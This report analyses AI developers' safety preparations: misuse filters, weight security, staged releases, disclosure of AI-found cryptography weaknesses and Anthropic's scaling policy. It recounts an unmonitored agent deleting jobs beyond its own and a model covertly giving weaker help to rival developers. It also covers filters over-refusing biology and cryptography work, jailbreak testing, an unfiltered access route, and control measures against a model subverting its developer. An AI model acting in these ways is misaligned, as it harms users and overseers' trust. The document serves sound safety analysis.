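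The best evidence that a developer's weight security is ready would be that a skilled team, paid to steal the weights, had tried hard and failed. Anthropic sets itself a weaker target, which is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. It observes in the same passage that security depends on the weakest link. The improvements left undone could include the one needed to fix that link.

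### Misuse filters and access rules

A misuse filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. To build its filters against biological weapons misuse, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly acceptable ones, and ones that might be acceptable but could also help with a weapon. It had a model write examples of each, then trained separate language models on them to tell harmful exchanges from permitted ones. These filters run alongside Claude and can stop an answer as Claude writes it.

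The filters mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably bypass a model's protections. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making a weapon is slow and failure-prone, so a model would be most useful to an attacker who could consult it repeatedly. Single facts that anyone can look up matter less. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), arguing that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single good answer could be enough. The experts probably know more about how such projects fail, but they were describing typical cases, and Mowshowitz is right that an attacker who has nearly succeeded needs much less help.

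After the filters run, slower and more accurate monitors review the traffic. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets. When it learns of a new one, it has a model generate many variations, trains the filter on those, and aims to have a fix within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions from some of the filters after Anthropic checks their identity, basic security and past compliance with its rules.

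Anthropic took at least seven months to build the first version of its safeguards. It published its plans for them in October 2024, saying its teams were already at work, and switched the safeguards on in May 2025. Repairs take much less time, so a developer that has already built a filter can adapt it to a new danger faster than it could build one from scratch.

Anthropic's standard for readiness requires protections to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". In practice, experts should need a long time to get past the protections, the company should notice when they do, and the filter should be running wherever people can reach the model. Anthropic failed to meet the last of these conditions.

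### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make models reliably behave as their developers intend. Its lead time is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how to do this for systems far more capable than today's. AI Lab Watch suggests assuming that, even after AI can replace top human scientists, it will take another five to ten years to build systems that people could safely trust with the largest decisions. If the lead time is close to that long, the timing rule gives developers no reason to delay alignment research.

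It is also unclear what would count as ready. Anthropic's roadmap had a goal for upholding the document that describes how Claude should behave. In October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal in its existing form while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful. By then it had published the document and begun to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It had also tested its safety arguments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, though less extensively than planned. The company had also checked whether its training data fitted the document, but it stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping an unproductive check is sensible, but retiring the goal left alignment as the only main area of the roadmap without a dated goal.

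A developer can prepare a second line of defence sooner. AI Lab Watch uses "control" to mean measures meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its developer. Testers assume that it is, and check whether the monitoring and restrictions would still prevent that harm. The measures should be ready by the time a model could plausibly carry out a plan to cause such harm, even if no one has seen a model try.

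Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's preparations for automated research would be inadequate even if it completed all of them. Better security deals with theft and some misuse, but does little about progress too fast for society to handle or a few people gaining too much power. He also objects that Anthropic treats misalignment as an occasional failure, whereas he expects it by default. That expectation is much disputed, but the gap he identifies is real either way, because better security cannot slow research down.

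### Records of what AI does inside the company

Developers increasingly let AI agents do their own engineering, and they need to be able to find out what those agents have done. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an agent on a sensitive computing cluster deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover that agent, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record to check.

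Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It had planned to achieve this by the time its models reached the threshold for automated research, but its target date of 1 January 2027 is later than that.

Full records burden staff, who lose some privacy, and create a new store of sensitive material to protect. A company could test whether its records are ready by picking a past piece of work at random and asking reviewers to reconstruct which people and models did what. If it repeatedly finds that the reviewers can't, or that some teams are exempt, the records are not ready.

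### Emergency plans and ways to raise concerns

An emergency plan sets out who can restrict or switch off a model, whom they have to tell, and what happens to customers who depend on it. A company can write one in a few weeks. AI Lab Watch recommends that the plan cover a pause in development, so that pausing is less disruptive if it becomes necessary. It also recommends planning what to do if a model is caught in deliberate subversion. The company would tell everyone, then either stop using the model or keep using it with the riskiest activities switched off and much closer checks on its output. A plan is ready when the people named in it have rehearsed it, including on a weekend when the chief executive is away.

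A fast response helps less if the company learns of the problem late. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 some contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the contractors could have been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

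People often notice what monitoring misses, so it should be easy for staff to report a problem without risking their jobs. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member receives it too. The board hears about reports every quarter. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An update Anthropic published in March 2026 lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach before they decide to report it.

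Rules for reporting concerns cost little and take weeks to write, but staff may need years to trust them. A company that has received no reports can't tell whether it has no problems or its employees are afraid to report them. It would learn more by asking employees in an anonymous survey whether they would use the reporting channel.

### Acting without proof in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them. The decision dated from its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. That model was far enough below the biological threshold not to need the safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks related to weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. It therefore decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed. It wanted the safeguards ready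 before they were necessary, and it expected their first version to have faults that would take time to fix.

The decision came only about three months before the launch. Anthropic could carry it out because its teams had been building the safeguards since at least the previous October.

The test results then supported the precaution. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, including some about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. These results did not prove that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice, but Anthropic could no longer rule that out. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with it, improved less and did not get the new protections. Anthropic said it was still studying Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

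Critics noticed that Anthropic had relaxed its security standard just before having to meet it. The third level of security in its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the exception was significant because a company's staff can be recruited or threatened.

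The precautionary label also caused some confusion. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was about an earlier promise that the company had changed. In a discussion of the post, one commenter asked how a model reaching the third level differs from being treated as if it had, and wondered whether this meant that Anthropic had not technically broken the promise. Users of Opus 4 got the same protection either way. But other duties can depend on a formal finding that a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer that always acts "as a precaution" might never make that finding.

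OpenAI did much the same two months later when it released ChatGPT Agent, which could do research in many steps, operate a web browser and run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the product High for biology and chemistry while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The model refused requests that might be meant to help with a weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious ones for experts to review.

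OpenAI had less evidence of a jump in capability than Anthropic did. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, found that the agent performed similarly to earlier OpenAI models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without the High rating. The agent's new tools may have justified the High rating. If they didn't, OpenAI should have applied it one model earlier. OpenAI kept the rating for its next major release, GPT-5.

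Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their stricter safeguards. Anthropic now promises in its policy to maintain or improve on its May 2025 protections, and to extend them to more kinds of use if a model crosses the policy's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI still rates its newest models High, which under its framework requires safeguards before release.

### A goal met early

One of Anthropic's roadmap goals was to become better at finding weaknesses in its own filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and announced on 19 October 2026 that it had met the goal.

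It had built an automated system for attacking the filters, and compared it with people who took part in its biology bug bounties between April and September. The system and the people worked on the same eight questions against three generations of the filter, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

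The margin is impressive, but eight questions used three times provide less evidence than 24 separate ones. Anthropic also judged the result itself, and the bounty hunters may not have been the strongest opponents. In August, Mowshowitz read the company's risk report as showing that Britain's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. A comparison with the institute would be a harder test.

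The result means that Anthropic can find weaknesses in days and repair them before most attackers find them, but it doesn't show that there are few weaknesses. Anthropic's head start will shrink if attackers get similar tools, so repairing weaknesses quickly matters as much as finding them quickly.

### A gap that lasted eleven months

Anthropic introduced its biology filters in May 2025 and worked to improve them, but until April 2026 they did not cover one large part of its traffic, the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to figures from the August 2026 *Risk Report* cited by The Next Web. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, but many suppliers' checks could not have stopped the kind of attacker the filters were meant to stop.

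The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have blocked, so no alarm could reach a reviewer.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written in those months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the rest were deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

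This is fairly reassuring about the past. The search depended on a model's judgment of what looked dangerous, but it covered the whole period, and planning a weapon would probably have left more of a trace. It is less reassuring about how well Anthropic knew its own safeguards. The company published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised the report's rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

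Mowshowitz thinks that is the right thing to worry about. If he heard that someone had defeated the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route with no filter. Months of work on making a filter harder to fool don't protect against traffic that never passes through it. A regular test could have caught the problem much sooner by sending, through every route to the model, a harmless message that the filter ought to block, then checking that it was blocked and recorded. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, which it did partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

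### Whether early safeguards waste effort

The usual objection to building safeguards early is that they cost money and block legitimate users to guard against a danger that may not exist. The evidence on filters partly supports this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that an early version of one filter increased computing use by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260.

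Such an average can hide a serious problem for a few people. If, hypothetically, 1% of requests concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, the filter would block 38% of biology requests. A vaccine researcher might then find the model useless, even though most users would never notice the filter.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Mowshowitz calls the filters released with the Mythos 5 generation "draconian" and says they covered everything biological. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it later consulted experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. The new version blocks many fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic checked that it still generally catches harmful ones. The objectors therefore had a point about the first version, but Anthropic corrected the mistake within months.

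Without safeguards, some people would probably have misused the models. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic is describing its own successes, and although the blocked requests are evidence of attempted misuse, they don't show that anyone could have made a weapon.

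Early work can also take effort away from other safeguards, which is why Anthropic postponed its research on extreme security. That was probably right, since blocking the difficult routes does little to stop a thief while easier ones remain open.

Much of the inconvenience to users begins when a developer switches a safeguard on. A developer can improve its security or its records years early without refusing anyone's request. It can also build a filter early and at first only record what the filter would have blocked, so that staff can find false alarms before they affect customers. Anthropic started blocking at once with Opus 4. This was reasonable given what its testers had told it about that model, but a developer whose models are further from the threshold can begin by only recording.

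## Deciding what to publish, release and tell governments

A developer that has tested its models and started on safeguards knows a good deal that nobody else does. It has to decide whether to publish its research, whether to release its models, and whether to warn others that a dangerous capability is near. It can do one of these without doing the others. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

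### Publishing research

A developer with a new result can publish all of it, publish the finding but not the method, give the details only to people who can act on them, or tell nobody. Publishing openly lets outsiders find mistakes, helps other researchers build on the work, and gives credit to the people who did it. For most AI research, these benefits are enough to justify publishing in full.

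The reasons to publish are weaker for methods that speed up capabilities. If a company publishes a way to train models with half the computing power, every developer gets closer to dangerous capabilities, including developers with no safeguards. A safety method protects people only where developers use it. If one company can catch a model that sabotages code and its rivals can't, the public still faces danger from the rivals' models. So a developer should usually publish safety methods quickly, even at some commercial cost, and take more time over methods that speed up capabilities.

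Labels such as "safety research" are not always reliable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A paper on the weaknesses of misuse filters may include a working method for bypassing them. Asking who could use a result, and for what, is more useful than asking which field it belongs to.

Secrecy also makes danger harder for outsiders to see. When Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed, it kept useful information from rivals, but it also left outsiders less able to check that speed. A company has commercial reasons to keep its best methods secret whatever the risk, so outsiders can't simply accept safety as the explanation. Often the developer can publish its measurements without revealing its methods, since rivals learn much less from "our models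 are improving twice as fast" than from an explanation of how the company did it.

### The dispute over cryptography

The hardest recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. On 2 December 2026, the American agencies for cyber policy (ONCD), code-breaking (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

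The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so repairing one program cannot remove them. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics and meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that the weaknesses exist and are not an immediate threat. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

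Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing an attack on a scheme that nobody yet depends on does little harm and may stop people from adopting the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic standards (quoted in Willison, 2026).

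The December findings needed different treatment because people were still relying on the weak methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that organisations need 8 months to switch and an attacker would find the weakness independently in 12 months.

| What the companies do | When attackers can use the weakness | When the switch is complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method at once | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months exposed |
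| Announce the weakness but withhold the method | Month 10, because the announcement encourages them to look | Month 8 | 2 months to spare |
| Say nothing for 6 months, then announce | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months exposed |

This supports what the companies eventually did, but also suggests that they and the government should not have waited long. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Delay matters even if nobody has an attack yet, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone finds a way to decrypt them.

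According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the research itself, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes coordination with governments and care over what researchers disclose, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have attacked it and failed, so fewer attacks would mean less reason for trust. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country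 or a few AI companies. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the article discloses this.)

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view that others could find them too. The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. No frontier developer can yet keep out the most capable states, so one of them could steal a finished attack on encryption from a company's computers.

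Once a developer has enough evidence to persuade defenders to switch, turning a weakness into a working attack mostly adds danger, so this kind of research seems worth limiting. Research on the replacements should continue at full speed, because billions of people will soon depend on them.

The restrictions may be hindering that second kind of work. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs says frontier models have refused to help his colleagues with ordinary academic research that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the restrictions could end independent research in his field, which the NSA has sought at various points over half a century. His evidence about refusals is anecdotal and only days old. Still, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why outside experts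 have to check AI-found results. If an attack recovers secret keys in a few hours, anyone can confirm it by running the code. For a subtler result, even a machine-checked proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, and it often takes a human expert to judge that. Giving vetted cryptographers access to less restricted models, as Anthropic already does for some security and biomedical organisations, would address much of Grubbs's complaint.

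### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can keep a model inside the company, give it to chosen partners, sell access to it as a service, or publish the weights. In a staged release, the developer moves through some of these options in turn, or releases increasingly large models, and watches what happens before going further.

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers, some of them on ways to detect machine-written text.

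When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People in a survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version, so releasing it added little risk. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Critics thought the staged release had been a publicity stunt that kept academics from studying the model.

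GPT-2 was almost certainly too weak to justify the alarm. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the caution worked, since a harmless model would have produced the same result. OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment, and it had some value as practice for stronger models. It showed that withholding a model that others knew how to build could delay its spread by months, but not years. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through its own service, partly so it could cut off people who misused the model.

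Anthropic staged its 2026 release by audience instead of model size. On 7 April it gave Mythos Preview to a group of technology companies through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had equally capable tools (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

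The case for limiting early access was stronger here than with GPT-2, because Anthropic had found specific flaws that the software's owners could confirm, whereas OpenAI had feared what people might do with fluent text. The drawback is that the developer chooses who gets a head start. Large technology companies were in the first group, while a hospital with old software had to wait for those companies' repairs to reach it.

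Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with filters, to the public. Two months was not enough time for everybody to prepare, and the filters were meant to protect those who weren't ready. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred other companies warned hospitals, water plants and others that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it announced a broad release of Astra but at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

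The filters on Fable 5 soon led to a dispute with the US government. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic understood the order to be about a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

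Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could obey it within hours because it ran the models itself. That control also meant paying customers lost a product overnight because of a disagreement between Anthropic and a government.

### Why published weights call for more caution

Nobody could have carried out such an order for a model with published weights. The developer can delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers, and anyone who has a copy can remove the safety training.

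Consider a model that, with invented numbers, has a 2% chance of a dangerous ability that its tests missed. If it has the ability, misuse does $100 million of harm a month. A developer that sells access notices after 2 months and withdraws the model, so the expected harm is

0.02 × 2 × $100 million = $4 million

If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues until society's defences catch up. If that takes 3 years, the expected harm is

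0.02 × 36 × $100 million = $72 million

That is 18 times as much. To make publishing the weights as safe as selling access, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a missed ability from 2% to about 0.1%. Its tests would also have to allow for improvements after release, because people will keep giving the published model better tools and extra training that raise its score.

The comparison makes hosted models look slightly better than they are. Thieves can steal their weights. Rivals can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes how open models, mainly Chinese, have repeatedly caught up with the leading companies this way.

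Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, hospitals can run it without sending records to anyone, and no company or government can switch it off. If equally capable weights are already public, one more set adds little risk, and the benefits may easily outweigh it. The case for caution is strongest when no equally capable weights are public. A developer in that position can sell access for some months, see what people manage to do with the model, and publish the weights later. It loses some goodwill and outside research by waiting, but it can still decide not to publish.

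### Warning others before and during training

A model can be dangerous before its release, so a warning issued at launch comes late. The cryptographic weaknesses, for example, were found in models that were not for sale outside the companies.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a large training run. He starts from the promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. They agreed to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

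| Information | What others could do with it | Who should get it, in Belfield's view |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers and public services could plan ahead | Depends: large public benefit, but rivals may learn release plans |
| Computing power | Governments could see whether the run crosses a regulatory threshold | Depends: it hints at costs and performance |
| Training data | Experts could look for risks, such as genetic sequences | Depends: companies often treat it as a trade secret |
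| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Governments could prepare for the risks | Depends: it tells rivals about performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Outsiders could judge whether the company would notice surprises | Public, except details that reveal weak points |
| Location, owner and energy source of the computers | Governments could help to protect the site | Depends: governments alone get any details that would help attackers |
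| Security measures | Governments could see where the company needs help | Public learns whether they are adequate; governments get the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Outsiders could judge how serious the testing is | Public |

Belfield argues that this would not be much of a burden because the company already has all the information. Officials could also check the answers against each other, because computing power, training time and the amount of data together give a rough idea of how capable a model will be. If a company plans to use ten times the computing power of its last model but expects no new abilities, officials should ask why.

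Belfield says only that companies must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits of disclosing the items that would help rivals most. A reasonable default would be to give governments the whole list before training starts, and to tell the public at least whether the company expects to approach a threshold, since a yes or no gives rivals little they can use.

The paper also assumes a large training run with a clear beginning and end. Developers that continually improve their models need to report at other times, such as when staff start using a new model or when a test result is well above the forecast. Pistillo and Stix, who proposed the warning zones described earlier, want the government institutes that receive such reports to exchange them with institutes in other countries.

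Early warning gives governments time to prepare, and Belfield thinks it makes them less likely to overreact when a model appears. But it can also start a race. A company that announces that its next model will find flaws in almost any software tells its rivals that this is possible and gives their investors a reason to fund it. This probably matters little if rivals are a few months behind and can see the same trends, and more if the company has made an unexpected discovery.

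Telling only governments reduces that problem but creates another, because governments have their own interests. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks other people's codes, so a hidden weakness is both a danger and an opportunity for it. VandeHei compares its scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says it is not entirely clear why officials keep this oversight secret. A company can limit this problem by agreeing in advance when it will tell the public, even if the technical details stay secret for longer.

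A public warning has to be specific enough for people to act on. In December the government urged an immediate speed-up of the move to new cryptography and, on the same day, denied any "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements could be consistent, because the move takes a long time. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged. Anthropic's unrelated paper on post-quantum methods had come out two days earlier, which made things worse. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson took the government's warning as support for preparing against quantum computers, although the warning also concerned what AI companies had found. Perhaps the most useful publication that week was Anthropic and OpenAI's timetable for moving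 their own systems, which they had brought forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other companies could compare their own plans with that date.

### Telling everyone the same thing

All of this depends on developers telling the truth about how close they are to dangerous capabilities. They may exaggerate their progress to attract investors or play it down to avoid rules. In September 2026, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

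Stratechery, a business newsletter, is sympathetic to people who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering for marketing purposes. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, then released a version of it two months later. When the government intervened in June, the company played down the danger. But Stratechery also accepts that the model was probably better at finding security flaws and that the cautious release was justified. It thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, which are also good for its business.

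Anthropic's April and June statements conflict less than they seem to, because the first described a model without the later filters and the second described a narrow way past those filters. Few people will work that out for themselves, so a claim about danger should name the model, the safeguards in place, the test and the remaining uncertainty. Readers can then see whether a later claim contradicts it. Holding a model back from sale makes a warning more believable because the company loses revenue, but scarcity can also help market the model.

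The simplest way for a company to avoid exaggeration and denial is to give investors, officials and the public the same account. If it tells investors that it has met a threshold, as Anthropic did in November for automated research, it should also state this in its safety documents. It can share some technical details only with governments, but it should give every audience the same overall judgment of how close it is to dangerous capabilities.

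Honesty also applies to how a product behaves. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model would give less effective help to people building rival frontier models, without telling them when it did so. Anthropic did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After objections, it changed the policy to send such requests to an older model and tell the user. The original policy would have misled others besides competitors. An outside researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have unknowingly tested a deliberately weakened model and concluded that automated research was further away than it was.

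## Making commitments that mean something

Disclosure shows outsiders how dangerous a developer's models are now, but they have to rely on the developer's promises to judge what it will do with its next models. A promise is of little use unless outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it, and even less if the developer can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Five forms of promise

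The table lists five versions, from strongest to weakest, of an invented promise about one safeguard, a filter against biological misuse.

| Form | Example | What would break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional if-then commitment | "If a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have failed to get past our filter." | Releasing such a model too early | The testers, and anyone who knows what the model can do |
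| Promise conditional on rivals | The same, "provided that our leading rivals do likewise" | Releasing too early while the rivals hold back | Only someone who knows every rival's safeguards |
| Public goal with published grading | "We aim to finish the filter by 1 July and will report whether we did." | Failing to report, or reporting falsely. Missing the date breaks nothing | Anyone, if the report is missing; insiders, if it is false |
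| Duty to explain | "If we release such a model without the filter, we will publish our reasons." | Releasing it and giving no reasons | Anyone who knows the filter is missing |
| Statement of principle | "We take biological risks seriously." | Almost nothing | Nobody |

Strong promises can be harder to check than weak ones. If a company's promise depends on its rivals, nobody can catch the company breaking it without knowing what safeguards every leading rival has, and companies keep much of this secret. A company with only a duty to explain may release whatever it likes, but everybody can see whether it has published an explanation.

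Precise wording helps, but it is easiest to find for the less important duties. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Anyone can check whether a deadline was met, but Anthropic summed up the policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and two honest experts could study the same model and disagree about whether the company had done that.

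### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company making a strong promise and later replacing it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic arranged its safeguards in levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It wrote in bold type that it would "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements.

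Anthropic used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better algorithms. It was therefore promising to stop training as well as to hold back products. Stopping training matters because a model can be stolen or escape before it is released.

Some of the triggers were unusually easy to check. For example, a model needed third-level safeguards if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to replicating itself without human help. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so.

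In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. According to GovAI, the second version, in October 2024, also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This made the promise conditional on rivals sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it, but the condition was in a footnote, and people remembered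 the promise without it.

### Four effects Anthropic hoped for

When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it listed four effects it had hoped for and judged how each had turned out.

Anthropic had wanted a "forcing function" inside the company. The idea was that staff would hurry to build certain safeguards if they could not launch a model without them. Anthropic reports that this worked, and gives its biological filters as the main example.

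Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy but defends it in his own name, says a formal promise made a difference because it gave many teams a common goal. A filter has to run inside the production systems, at a cost the company can afford, and also wherever partners offer the model. Somebody has to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks. The teams that do this work have different managers and priorities, and without a common goal some of them would probably have left it undone. Karnofsky is still unsure whether this particular protection deserved all the effort it got.

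He is less happy with the effect on security. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the company had promised. Some believed the standard required that even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them, while others thought it did not cover such people. Because Anthropic's own staff could not agree on what would break the promise, outsiders had little chance of judging whether the company had kept it.

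The second effect was a "race to the top", in which other companies would copy the policy and governments might build on it. Anthropic considers this a success too. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers have since drawn on the idea.

Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other developers and governments to act, but its ambiguous test results mostly prevented this.

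Anthropic's last hope was that governments would help with safeguards too demanding for one company, such as protection against the most capable states. It had expected the world to see the danger by the time it needed those safeguards. Instead, it says, governments moved slowly and came to care more about competitiveness and economic growth.

The policy therefore influenced Anthropic's staff, and companies and lawmakers who were willing to copy a document. It did much less to persuade anyone else to make a serious sacrifice.

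### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince the public that the risk was high, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the company could not meet the requirements at the higher levels on its own. It could have kept the promise in name by defining those levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the point of the policy.

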